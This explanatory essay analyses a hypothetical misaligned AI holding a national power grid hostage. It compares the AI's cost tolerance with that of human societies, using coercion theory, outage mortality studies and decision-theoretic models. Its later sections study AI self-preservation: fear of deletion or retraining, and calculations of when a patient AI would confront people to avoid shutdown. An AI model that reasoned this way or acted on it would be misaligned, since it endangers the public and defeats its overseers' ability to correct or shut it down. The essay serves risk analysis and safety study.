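# Cost tolerance of a misaligned AI and of human societies in infrastructure crises

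## What does it mean to say that one side can bear more than the other?

Cost tolerance is the largest total loss that one side in a dispute will accept rather than give the other side what it demands. Political scientists used the idea in the 1970s to try to explain how France and the United States could lose wars against far weaker opponents. It also matters in a hypothetical conflict between human societies and a misaligned AI that does not suffer at all.

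Suppose that a misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject) gains control of a country's electricity supply. It turns the power off and tells the government that it will restore power once the government meets a specific demand. The AI feels no pain, and it can spend the outage in suspension, which means that it stops running but keeps its stored files so that it can start again later. People can't do this, and some of them begin to die within days. The outage is a contest of endurance only if the AI can restore the supply, engineers can't quickly do so without it, and nobody can quickly find and delete the AI.

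A misaligned AI may well suffer less than people in an infrastructure crisis, and people may still hold out longer. Many people's first reaction is that the AI has the upper hand, because it loses little or nothing by waiting while people lose a great deal and so will concede first. Others reply that this assumes people will put up with little, when people under threat put up with far more than outsiders expect.

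### Coercion and the power to hurt

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm, or by promising to stop harm already under way. The standard account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguishes coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Someone using brute force only has to overcome the opponent's strength to take what they want, whereas a coercer needs the opponent to do something and so must work on the opponent's wants and fears. American officers tend to dislike this idea, according to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, because it implies that a coercer depends on the enemy's cooperation, however reluctant.

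This dependence matters in the hostage scenario because an AI that could take what it wanted would have no reason to ask for it. The demand is a sign that the government has something the AI can't get alone.

Schelling also argues that hurting people gives a coercer leverage only if the victim expects further harm, knows what the coercer wants, believes the harm will stop on compliance, and would lose less by complying than by suffering the harm. Deaths that have already happened therefore help the AI only as evidence of what it will do next. Whether complying is the smaller loss depends partly on the stakes, which are what a side loses if it concedes. The stakes are low for a government asked to release one file from a server, but for one asked to hand over the country's armed forces permanently, they are so high that there may be no outage bad enough to make conceding the better choice.

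Schelling writes that suffering requires a victim "that can feel pain or has something to lose". The argument that an AI can bear more than a society relies on the AI's inability to feel pain and overlooks what it has to lose. An AI that makes demands of a government has goals, and it can fail to get what it wants. A system without goals would have nothing to lose, and threats would be wasted on it, much as Schelling says the threat of a collision is wasted on an unmanned vehicle, but such a system would not make demands either.

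This way of thinking stops applying if the AI is too powerful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys resources, so some deal would leave both sides better off. It applies the model only to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. A much weaker system poses little risk, and a vastly stronger one has no need to bargain, just as people do not bargain with ants. The hostage scenario falls in the wide range between these extremes.

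Schelling also points out that the people who suffer and the people who decide are different, which complicates any talk of "a society's" cost tolerance. During the air raids of 1940, the bombs were pure pain for Londoners, but for Churchill and his government they were mostly a source of inefficiency, since they made people late for work or afraid to go. The fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce him. A cabinet with its own generators might hold out longer than the public would choose to, or it might give in earlier because it fears the public's anger. Any single figure for what "people" will accept therefore depends on a political judgment about whose losses count and who does the counting.

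### Stakes, willingness to suffer and resolve

Rosen (1972) distinguished strength from the readiness to absorb losses in his title, *War power and the willingness to suffer*. The political scientist Andrew Mack, who credits Rosen with treating that readiness as a critical factor in wars between unequal opponents, tried to explain where it comes from.

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asks why local forces in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus and elsewhere got what they wanted from industrial powers that they had no means of defeating. None of them could invade the other side's homeland. At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. France gave up Indochina after the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which involved only 3 per cent of the French forces there. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels'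 organisation in the capital and the rebels never regained the military initiative, but France still abandoned the struggle within four years.

Mack's explanation is that the two sides had different stakes. The war was total for the insurgents, who faced occupation, but limited for the outside power, which would survive a defeat. For the outside power, the war therefore had to compete with the other priorities of voters, ministries and interest groups. People accept casualties and taxes as necessary when their own country's security is in danger, but otherwise they begin to ask what purpose these sacrifices serve. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

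This is a serious problem for the inference from "suffers less" to "lasts longer". The war imposed enormous costs on the Algerians, and it was the French who stopped. But Mack's cases do not show that people would outlast an AI, for two reasons. It isn't obvious who plays which part. If conceding means deletion for the AI and only some embarrassment for the government, then the AI is the side fighting for survival, and the government is the distant power wondering whether it's worth the trouble. If the demand would leave people permanently at the AI's mercy, the parts are reversed. The other reason is that Mack's mechanism runs through domestic politics. France gave up because French people disagreed with each other about the war. A single AI system might have no factions and no elections, and nothing that corresponds to war weariness. (Mack would also object to resting the whole case on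 one asymmetry. He thought that accounts built on the willingness to suffer, or on any other single difference, missed the overall picture.)

Scholars often group arguments like Mack's under the "balance of resolve", a comparison of both sides' resolve in a dispute, used to predict who concedes. Arreguin-Toft (2001) notes that Robert Pape, who studied coercion by air power, placed Mack among balance-of-interest arguments and regarded these as closely related to balance-of-resolve arguments. Having a lot to lose is still different from standing firm, and the political scientist Joshua Kertzer has devoted much of his work to that difference.

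Resolve is a side's willingness to keep going despite costs and risks. In *Resolve in International Politics* (2016), Kertzer describes it as steadfastness of purpose, something like willpower. It is the extent to which an actor sticks to an aim when tempted to back down, as distinct from the aim itself. On his account, resolve depends both on the situation, including the costs of fighting and of backing down, and on traits such as how people weigh the future against the present, how they feel about risk and honour, and how much self-control they have. In *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017), he tested part of this account with experiments on public opinion about military interventions. He reports that attitudes to time and risk help explain why certain costs of war matter more to some people than to others. However, the participants were answering survey questions about wars abroad, which is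 very different from living through an infrastructure crisis without heating.

The definition fits an AI awkwardly, because willpower is for resisting temptation and a system that feels nothing may have no temptation to resist. A government might judge that its stakes justify losing 10,000 units, by whatever measure it uses, and then give up after losing 3,000 because the people in charge are exhausted and frightened. An AI might go exactly as far as its goals justify. That would be a limited advantage, since it would keep the AI from stopping early but would not increase the loss its goals justify.

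Kertzer also warns against inferring resolve from the outcome, which is hard to avoid here. Analysts conclude that the United States must have been less resolved in Vietnam because it lost, then use its lack of resolve to explain the loss. A claim about the balance of resolve is useful only if it rests on evidence gathered before anyone knows who won. Such evidence is scarce even for states. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by Kertzer, notes that resolve can't be observed directly and that another side's breaking point is hard to work out. Analysts can at least debate the long record of human societies under siege, blockade and bombing, but they have no such record for AI systems.

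Each side's resolve can also change during the dispute. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes a feedback loop: when one side comes to believe that the other is more resolved, its own resolve may fall, which may raise the other's, and so on. The paper finds evidence of such reasoning in a survey experiment. If the same thing happened in an outage, the widespread belief that a machine can wait forever could weaken people's resolve, whether or not the belief was true.

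### Rate, total and time

The argument that the AI must win because it suffers less runs together three quantities:

- the rate of loss, *r*, which is how much a side loses per day;
- the cost tolerance, *C*, which is the total loss it will accept before conceding;
- the holding time, *T*, which is how many days it can last.

If a side takes losses at a steady rate *r* and can bear a total loss of *C*, it can last for a time *T* = *C* / *r*. A side that suffers less has a lower *r*, but we can't conclude that it will last longer without also comparing the two sides' values of *C*.

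Take an example. People lose 100 units a day and will accept 10,000, so they last 100 days. The AI loses 1 unit a day and will accept 50, so it lasts 50 days. The AI suffers a hundred times less and concedes first, because people will accept two hundred times as much. The numbers are invented. They show only that suffering less need not mean lasting longer, and equally invented numbers will give the opposite result:

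| Side | Loss per day | Total loss it accepts | Days it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| AI | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| AI with a smaller daily loss | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| People whose losses grow | 100 on day 1, 200 on day 2, and so on | 10,000 | under 14 |

The last row matters because losses are unlikely to stay steady in a power failure, where stored fuel, water and medicine run down together. If the daily loss grows by 100 each day, the total is 9,100 after thirteen days and passes 10,000 during the fourteenth. People with the same cost tolerance now give in long before an AI that lasts 50 days.

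The formula can compare the two sides without converting their losses into a common unit. People might count lives, and the AI might count whatever its goals make valuable. The formula divides each side's total by its own daily loss, so the units cancel and both results are in days.

The AI is in its strongest position when *r* = 0, meaning it loses nothing each day of an outage. It then never reaches its limit, however small, so an AI that barely cares about its demand could outwait a whole country. This advantage depends on the daily loss being zero and not just small. An AI that feels no pain may still lose something each day, since delay and the risk of deletion are losses for a system with goals.

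The formula also treats cost tolerance as a limit on total losses that a side sets at the start. This conflicts with Schelling's point about future harm. By day 99, the people in the example have lost 9,900 units that they cannot recover by conceding, and they are choosing what to do about the days still to come. Some will want to continue so that their sacrifice is not wasted, and others will decide they have lost enough. Assuming a fixed limit is good enough for separating the three quantities, but it is a poor guide to what anyone would do on day 99.

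### How hypothetical the scenario is

No AI system is known to have held a country's infrastructure hostage. Coercion begins only when an AI agent tells someone what they must do to make the harm stop, so unauthorised access to a computer system, such as a break-in to take information, is not enough.

Even exercises for policymakers have tended to leave out the AI's demand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND game in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack, but the scenario gave those agents no known motives. Players in that position can fight the agents or try to contain them, but they can't concede because they haven't been told what conceding would involve.

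A hostage-taker also needs an outage that lasts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper from July, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and sustained effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work through complicated classification rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to increase the strategic potential of such operations considerably, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

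That is a forecast about cyber operations as tools of statecraft. Applied to a misaligned AI, it suggests that the shortage of experts would matter less and that government secrecy rules presumably wouldn't matter at all. The AI would still have trouble predicting the effects of an attack, which is a bigger problem for coercion than for sabotage. A saboteur can accept more damage than it planned, but an AI that offers to turn the power back on has to be able to do it. If the grid breaks in ways the AI did not foresee, the AI has nothing to offer in exchange for concessions.

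## How quickly does a long power failure cost lives?

A widespread power failure can kill people on its first day, but the early deaths are few and mostly among people who depend on machines, carers or regular treatment. How fast daily deaths rise after that depends on the weather and on how long generators and stored supplies last.

### The sequence of failures

The most detailed account of what fails, and when, is a 2011 report from the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises Germany's parliament. *What happens during a blackout*, by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, describes what would follow if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. It is a scenario based on interviews, regulations and shorter outages, not a record of events.

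In the first hours, the danger is greatest for people whose treatment needs electricity. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Older machines stop at once, and newer ones stop later the same day, when their batteries run out. Most German dialysis centres probably have no backup power. Medical equipment and emergency-call systems in people's homes stop too, so relatives start bringing patients to hospital. Traffic lights fail and accidents increase, and some people cannot call an ambulance because phone networks are overloaded.

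Hospitals last longer, since German rules require them to keep essential systems running for 24 hours. Their generators typically supply 5 to 10 per cent of normal demand, which is enough for ventilators, emergency operating theatres and refrigerated blood, but not for large scanners or the canteen. Nursing homes and dialysis centres then send their patients to hospitals whose own fuel is running low.

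Over the first three days, a power failure also begins to endanger people who were healthy when it started. Raised tanks can keep water flowing for a few hours to a day. Waterworks with generators can carry on at reduced output, but Petermann and colleagues expect the generator fuel to last only about five days. People in tall buildings lose water sooner. During New York's 2003 blackout, the pumps failed in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Without water, people can't flush toilets or wash properly, which raises the risk of disease.

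Cash machines and card payments stop on the first day, so people with money in the bank may be unable to buy food. Shop shelves empty within two to five days. Medicines that need refrigeration spoil within a day in most pharmacies, and insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid run short during the first week. In winter, unheated nursing homes cool quickly. Some people also die of carbon monoxide poisoning from using generators and cooking appliances indoors, which *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists as a major hazard of widespread outages.

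Petermann and colleagues expect shops and households to run out of food by the end of the first week unless new supplies arrive. They also expect medical care in the affected area to collapse without outside help. Hospital pharmacies must hold enough stock for two weeks of average demand, but demand in a disaster is well above average. About 60,000 to 80,000 people in Germany need dialysis, and those with total kidney failure can survive only a few days or weeks without it. In a footnote, Petermann and colleagues cite an estimate that an outage of several weeks would kill a five-digit number of people.

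Their account gives much less detail about what happens after the second week, when nearly everything depends on deliveries. Germany keeps large reserves of fuel and some grain, and tankers can load fuel by gravity without electricity. But getting these supplies to the right places is difficult when officials can't phone each other. Farms would also lose many pigs and poultry early on, so food would stay scarce for some time after the power came back.

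### Deaths in real outages

Most outages that researchers have studied ended within a few days, so they are evidence only about the start of this sequence. Researchers usually measure excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season.

The New York blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003 has one of the highest measured death rates. Anderson and Bell used a regression model to estimate that there were about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28 per cent. Accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by about 25 per cent. Most of the 90 deaths must have been non-accidental, because accidents normally account for few deaths. Researchers have suggested that vulnerable people had to climb stairs when lifts stopped, waited longer for ambulances and found pharmacies closed. Heat and air pollution may also have contributed to the deaths.

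The outage that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was milder, lasting about ten hours in spring weather. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily monitoring of deaths to estimate 147 excess deaths over three days, or 4.2 per cent above normal. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −35 to 330, so the data were also compatible with no effect.

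A larger study followed a year later. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained statistical models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, holidays and COVID-19, and used the best of them to predict the deaths Spain and Portugal would have had without the outage. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. Portugal had no clear increase. (Konstantinoudis and Riou call the Spanish increase 2.4 per cent, which is hard to square with 4.2 per cent for 147 deaths. Their percentage implies about 7,000 expected deaths in three days, when Spain normally has about half that.)

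Over the whole week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain shrank to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer people died later in the week. A government might weigh such deaths differently from those of people with decades to live, though few would say so publicly.

Results for other places vary. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise in mortality of about 11 per cent in the three days after a typhoon cut Tokyo's power in 2019, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports that an outage in the Tokyo area had little effect on mortality.

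Longer outages usually come with a disaster that itself kills people, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the loss of power added. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* partly avoids this problem by comparing residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with residents of homes that kept it. Losing power was associated with roughly 25 per cent higher mortality within seven days and 10 per cent higher within thirty.

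### Why counts of the same event differ

In Spain, the official count was seven deaths, while researchers estimated about 150 excess deaths. An official count includes only deaths that someone has linked to the power failure, which is easy for a carbon monoxide poisoning but hard for a heart attack on the stairs. Excess deaths include the heart attack, but the total depends on how many deaths the researchers expected and how many days they included.

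Millions of Texas homes lost power in freezing weather during the winter storm of February 2021. The state health department eventually counted 246 deaths. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths that week with the expected number and estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the outage from those the cold would have caused anyway.

Death estimates differ most for Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left much of the island without power for months. The government's count stood at 64 for most of the following year. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017 from a survey of 3,299 households. The estimate was scaled up from a small number of deaths in the sample, so its interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498. Researchers at George Washington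 University used death registrations and accounted for the many people who had left the island, which lowers the expected number of deaths. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, and the government adopted that figure.

Kishore and colleagues also found that households went without electricity for 84 days on average in 2017, and that interrupted medical care accounted for about a third of the deaths people reported. Puerto Rico is therefore the best available evidence on an outage lasting months, although the storm also wrecked roads and houses, and ships and aircraft kept bringing supplies.

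### A blackout during a heat wave

In models, hot weather can change these numbers greatly. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated five-day heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with and without electricity. In the blackout scenario, each city has no power for 48 hours and regains it gradually over the next 72. They combined climate models, building models and survey data on daily routines to estimate the temperature each resident would experience.

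The blackout raised heat deaths from 2 to 6 in Atlanta, from 107 to 221 in Detroit, and from 19 to about 13,250 in Phoenix, nearly 1 per cent of that city's population. Stone and colleagues describe the Phoenix increase as "about 700%", but going from 1.3 to 917 deaths per 100,000 people is roughly a 700-fold increase. They estimated that more than half of Phoenix's residents would need emergency care, in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency department beds.

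The Phoenix result depends on the severe assumptions that nobody leaves home, even to drive somewhere cooler, and that the city doesn't evacuate anyone or open cooling centres with generators. In a real blackout, people would do some of these things, although a blackout covering several states would leave them fewer places to go.

The method also extrapolates a long way. Health researchers have no established curve linking deaths to indoor heat, so Stone and colleagues converted each person's heat exposure into an equivalent outdoor temperature and applied curves based on past outdoor temperatures and deaths. In Phoenix, 99 per cent of homes have central air conditioning, so indoor temperatures normally change little with the weather. A 6°C rise in what people experience therefore converts into a much larger rise outdoors, probably far beyond anything in the historical data. A blackout in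 extreme desert heat would plausibly be a catastrophe, but the estimate of 13,250 deaths is very uncertain.

### From a daily rate to a total

Multiplying the deaths expected each day by the measured percentage increase and by the number of days gives the cumulative toll. The figures of García-García and colleagues imply about 3,500 expected deaths in three days in Spain, or nearly 1,200 a day. In a country of about that size, with 50 million people and 1,200 expected deaths a day, a 4 per cent increase means 48 extra deaths a day, or 144 in three days.

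The first row below keeps the rate constant at roughly Spain's level in mild weather, and the second at roughly New York's level in August. In the third, the rate starts at 4 per cent, rises to 28 per cent on day 4 as reserves run out, and reaches 100 per cent on day 15, when twice as many people die as on a normal day. The last row shows the result if emergency supplies of fuel, water and medicine prevent half of the excess deaths from day 4 onwards.

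| Assumption | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, steady 4% | 144 | 672 | 2,880 |
| Hot weather, steady 28% | 1,008 | 4,704 | 20,160 |
| Mild weather, reserves run out | 144 | 3,840 | 59,040 |
| The same, with emergency supply | 144 | 1,992 | 29,592 |

Only the 4 and 28 per cent rates come from measurements. The doubling of the death rate and the effect of emergency supply are invented. Spain had its power back within a day, so 4 per cent over three days probably understates the effect of three days without electricity. New York differs from a whole country in other ways besides its weather.

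The table shows that most deaths in a long outage come late. In the third row, the first three days account for about 0.25 per cent of the 60-day total. The early toll is therefore a poor predictor of the final one, and supplies that arrive in the second week can still prevent most of the deaths.

Extreme heat could reverse this pattern. If the whole country had the death rate that Stone and colleagues calculated for Phoenix, about 460,000 people would die in five days. At their rate for Atlanta, 700 would die.

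### Would most people die within a year?

Discussions of long blackouts often cite a much larger number: 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year. The claim goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics across a continent. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a novel he had read before publication, *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of the population is dead a year after such an attack. He asked William Graham, who chaired the official commission on the threat, whether this was realistic.

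Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support perhaps 30 million people, or 10 per cent of that population.

People then gave the number more weight as it was repeated. In 2015, Power Magazine's *Expert* covered Senate testimony by the former CIA director James Woolsey, who gave two estimates of the share of Americans who would die within about a year, two-thirds and 90 per cent, and attributed them to the commission's 2008 report. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes another commissioner, Wood, who spoke of tens of millions of deaths or many more, because the country would miss a harvest and have no refrigeration or transport.

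Graham is guessing how many people the land could feed without modern technology. He may be right that a country with no electricity, fuel or transport for a year would suffer mass starvation, but his conclusion holds only if all three stay lost that long, with no repairs and little help from abroad. An EMP attack might come closer to this because it could destroy large transformers and damage vehicles. In the hostage scenario, the AI can restore power only if much of the equipment still works, and many trucks and ships would work too.

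For 90 per cent of the 50 million people in the example to die in a year, about 123,000 would have to die every day, a hundred times the normal number. The largest measured increase in deaths in New York was 28 per cent. In Puerto Rico, months without reliable power coincided with the deaths of roughly 1 person in 1,100, according to the George Washington University estimate. Puerto Rico had outside help, which a whole country might not get, so these figures don't rule out a far higher death toll, but no measured outage supports the 90 per cent figure.

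### Early deaths and social collapse

People begin to die within days. In mild weather, these early deaths are mostly among dialysis patients, people who use oxygen or ventilators at home, and the very old and frail. Healthy adults are in serious danger later, if water and food run out and nobody brings more. A heat wave or a hard winter puts them in danger sooner.

Petermann and colleagues write that a collapse of society would be almost impossible to prevent, but they describe in detail only the failure of supplies and services, which is not the same thing. They are much less sure how people would behave. They expect some to become aggressive and others to cooperate, and they doubt many common assumptions about panic and apathy.

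The people at risk in the first days are also a fairly small group, and hospitals and care services know who many of them are. A government can save a lot of them by sending fuel to dialysis centres and nursing homes first, or by moving patients to places that still have power. In a regional outage, those places may be a few hours away by road. If the whole country loses power, patients can only be moved across a border, and those who stay depend on generators.

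## What does an outage cost an AI that feels no pain and can be suspended?

A suspended AI loses time it could have spent pursuing its goals, and each day of suspension brings some chance that people will delete or alter it. If the AI cares about the distant future, that risk can matter far more than the lost time.

### Pain and cost

In bargaining theory, a cost is anything that leaves a side further from what it is trying to achieve. Pain is one example, but a side can have costs without it. Goldstein's bargaining model works the same way for a country and a computer program. If a side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and the war destroys 20 per cent of it, then war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total to that side.

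Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the idea to AI. He defines an AI's cost of conflict as the "goal output" it loses if bargaining fails, which is the amount it would have produced of whatever it is trying to produce. Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems experience and assumes only that they act as if they had goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. If an outage stops it for ten days, it loses ten days of theorems, even though it feels no boredom or fear.

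An AI that feels no pain is free of several pressures that make people give in. It doesn't tire, so its judgement need not be worse on day 60 than on day 1. It doesn't fear the next day or grieve for anyone. A single AI also has no voters who could turn against the contest.

Dread is a good example because researchers have modelled it. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) examines when it makes sense to wait for a reward or put off a loss. People usually prefer to put a loss off, because a loss next year weighs less on them than the same loss today. The paper treats dread as an extra harm that a person suffers until the loss comes. If the weight of a future loss shrinks by 5 per cent per period, and dread adds harm equal to 7.5 per cent of the loss per period, the person does better to take the loss at once. This fits experiments in which some people chose a larger electric shock sooner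 over a smaller one later.

A government might concede for a similar reason, to end the dread of the coming weeks, even if its losses so far were modest. An AI without dread would have an advantage because it wouldn't be under this pressure, but dread is only one of the harms of waiting.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could suffer. Some think any system with the right organisation could be conscious, whatever it is made of, while others think consciousness requires a living body. No accepted test settles the question. If a misaligned AI could suffer, an outage might hurt it while it was running, but suspension presumably would not, because nothing would be running.

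### What survives a power cut

A trained AI model is stored as files containing the numbers that training produced. Drives keep data without electricity, so these files survive a power cut. Working memory, which holds the calculations a computer is currently doing, loses its contents within moments of the power going out. An AI that suddenly lost power would therefore lose anything it had not saved, but someone could later restart it from the files.

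Data centres can keep running when the grid fails. Batteries power them for some minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run until the fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' worth of fuel on site. Many operators store more and have contracts for deliveries, but in a long outage they would compete for diesel with hospitals and waterworks, and a government would probably decide who got it.

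Stored files don't last forever either. JEDEC, the semiconductor standards body, requires business solid-state drives to hold their data for three months without power at 40°C, and consumer drives for a year at 30°C. Both figures apply to drives at the end of their rated life, so newer drives should hold data much longer. Batteries in idle machines also run down, and metal parts corrode in buildings without climate control.

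These limits matter little over a few weeks. A city without power or outside help would be in desperate trouble long before the average drive lost its data, so the AI does have an advantage here. What it gives up while suspended matters more.

### What suspension takes away

An AI can't act, observe or negotiate while it is suspended. It wouldn't know if the government made an offer or engineers restored half the grid.

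A fully suspended AI also can't turn the power back on, so a government that gave in to it would get nothing in return. Some part of the system has to keep running for the AI to bargain, and that part needs electricity, cooling and a network connection. The hostage argument tends to combine the advantages of both states, since it relies on an AI that can make demands and keep promises but needs nothing to run.

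A suspended AI also depends on someone else to restart it. Whoever restores power to its machines can choose not to run it, or to run it under restrictions it would not have accepted before.

Anyone who holds an AI's files can delete them or retrain the model. Retraining may be as bad as deletion for an AI with goals, since the altered system would use its abilities for something else. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested which of two outcomes language models preferred, then asked them about a future in which that preference had flipped. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures that reversed their strongest preferences. The models were only answering questions, and the paper says that the results don't show present models actively resisting such changes. Tests of whether models resist shutdown have given mixed results, which depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

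Rivals may also overtake an AI that isn't running. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power relative to humanity over time, because developers will train them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. He argues that this makes war more likely, since the declining side has a reason to strike early. A suspended AI would miss these improvements while developers in places that still had electricity carried on. After six months, newer systems could be better than it at everything, and it would have lost power relative to them and perhaps relative to humanity.

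### Calculating the expected loss

Two quantities capture most of this: the time the AI loses and the risk that it never comes back. Let *u* be the value to the AI of one day's work, *p* the chance on any given day that people permanently remove it, and *V* the value of the future it would then lose. Its expected loss per day is

*u* + *p* × *V*.

This is the AI's daily loss *r*, so its endurance is unlimited only if both terms are zero. The first term could be zero for an AI whose goal is to finish one long calculation with no deadline, since it may lose nothing by finishing a month late. The second is zero only if nobody has any chance of removing the AI, or if the AI places no value on its future.

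If an AI has a daily chance *p* of being removed, its chance of surviving *t* days is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Its chance of surviving 30 days is 0.99^30 = 0.74 if the daily chance of removal is 1 per cent, and 0.95^30 = 0.21 if it is 5 per cent. The table also gives the expected losses for an AI that values its future at 1,000 days of work.

| Daily chance of removal | Survives 30 days | Survives 90 days | Expected loss on the first day | Expected loss over 30 days |
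|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 day of work | 30 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 91% | 2 | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 40% | 11 | 286 |
| 5% | 21% | 1% | 51 | 801 |

At a 1 per cent daily risk of removal, the AI loses eleven units on the first day, ten from that risk and one from lost time. If it valued its future at 100,000 days of work, it would lose 1,001 units that day. An AI with large ambitions for its future therefore loses more from the same risk than one with small ambitions. It won't necessarily concede sooner, because winning its demand may secure that future, which would also raise its cost tolerance.

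Nobody knows what the daily chance would be, because it depends on how well people can find and reach the AI's files and hardware. Copies in several places would lower it. But 1 per cent a day is a high risk by human standards. If an outage doubled the normal 1,200 deaths a day in the example country of 50 million people, each person's average chance of dying on a given day would be about 1 in 20,000. A 1 per cent daily chance of removal is roughly 200 times that risk. The comparison slightly understates what people stand to lose, because they care about each other's deaths as well as their own, but a single AI can lose everything in one day more easily than a society of 50 million can.

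The AI might not know its own risk. Suppose it thinks its daily risk of not surviving is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, an average of 3 per cent. A steady 3 per cent risk would give it a 6 per cent chance of surviving 90 days. Under its uncertainty, the chance is about 21 per cent, the average of 40 per cent at the lower risk and 1 per cent at the higher. If it survives the first 30 days, it should raise the probability that it faces the lower risk from 50 to 78 per cent, which reduces its estimate of the daily risk from 3 to 1.9 per cent.

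Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general version of this result. When the danger is uncertain, the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. In one simple case it follows the curve 1 / (1 + *ht*), where *h* is the average hazard and *t* is the delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. A rational agent would discount this way if it didn't know how dangerous waiting was, although psychologists often treat the pattern as a quirk of human impatience.

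An AI that survived the first few weeks might therefore have good reason to become more patient, but only if the danger stayed the same. If people got better at searching as the outage went on, the daily chance of removal would rise, and surviving the first month would be much weaker evidence that the AI would survive the second.

### Would an AI have unlimited patience?

An AI with goals may not be willing to wait forever, because it has some way of weighing the present against the future. Decision theorists usually represent this with a discount factor, γ, which is the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of the value of the same reward today. An agent with γ = 0.99 is much more patient than one with γ = 0.5.

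Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses this to ask when a misaligned AI would try to seize control from people. In his model, the AI earns one unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. If it cooperates, people have a chance *p* of shutting it down permanently at each step. If it confronts them, it pays a cost *C* once, and nobody can ever shut it down. The two choices are worth

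- cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Without the risk of shutdown it would be worth 100, so the risk halves the value of the AI's future. Confronting people is worth 99 − *C*, so it is the better choice if *C* is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9, facing a 10 per cent risk, would confront people only if *C* were below about 3.7. One with γ = 0.5 wouldn't confront them even at a 50 per cent risk.

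Saklakov concludes that far-sighted misaligned AI systems have a strong incentive to take over. The same formulas show why a far-sighted AI would dislike a long suspension. Patience makes the future more valuable, which makes any continuing risk of losing it worse. As γ approaches 1, the limit of unlimited patience, the value of carrying on under a risk *p* approaches 1/*p*. At that limit, an AI facing a 1 per cent risk per day can expect only 100 days of reward on average, or 20 if the risk is 5 per cent. While suspended, it also loses the daily reward.

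Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which is a large assumption for a hostage-taker. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q* and that the AI is gone for good if it fails. The patient AI in the first example, with a confrontation cost of 1, would then confront only if 99*q* − 1 were greater than 50.25, which requires a success rate above about 52 per cent. The AI with γ = 0.9 would need about 70 per cent. An AI that was certain of deletion after the current step would have almost nothing to lose, and with γ = 0.99 it would act on a chance of just over 2 per cent.

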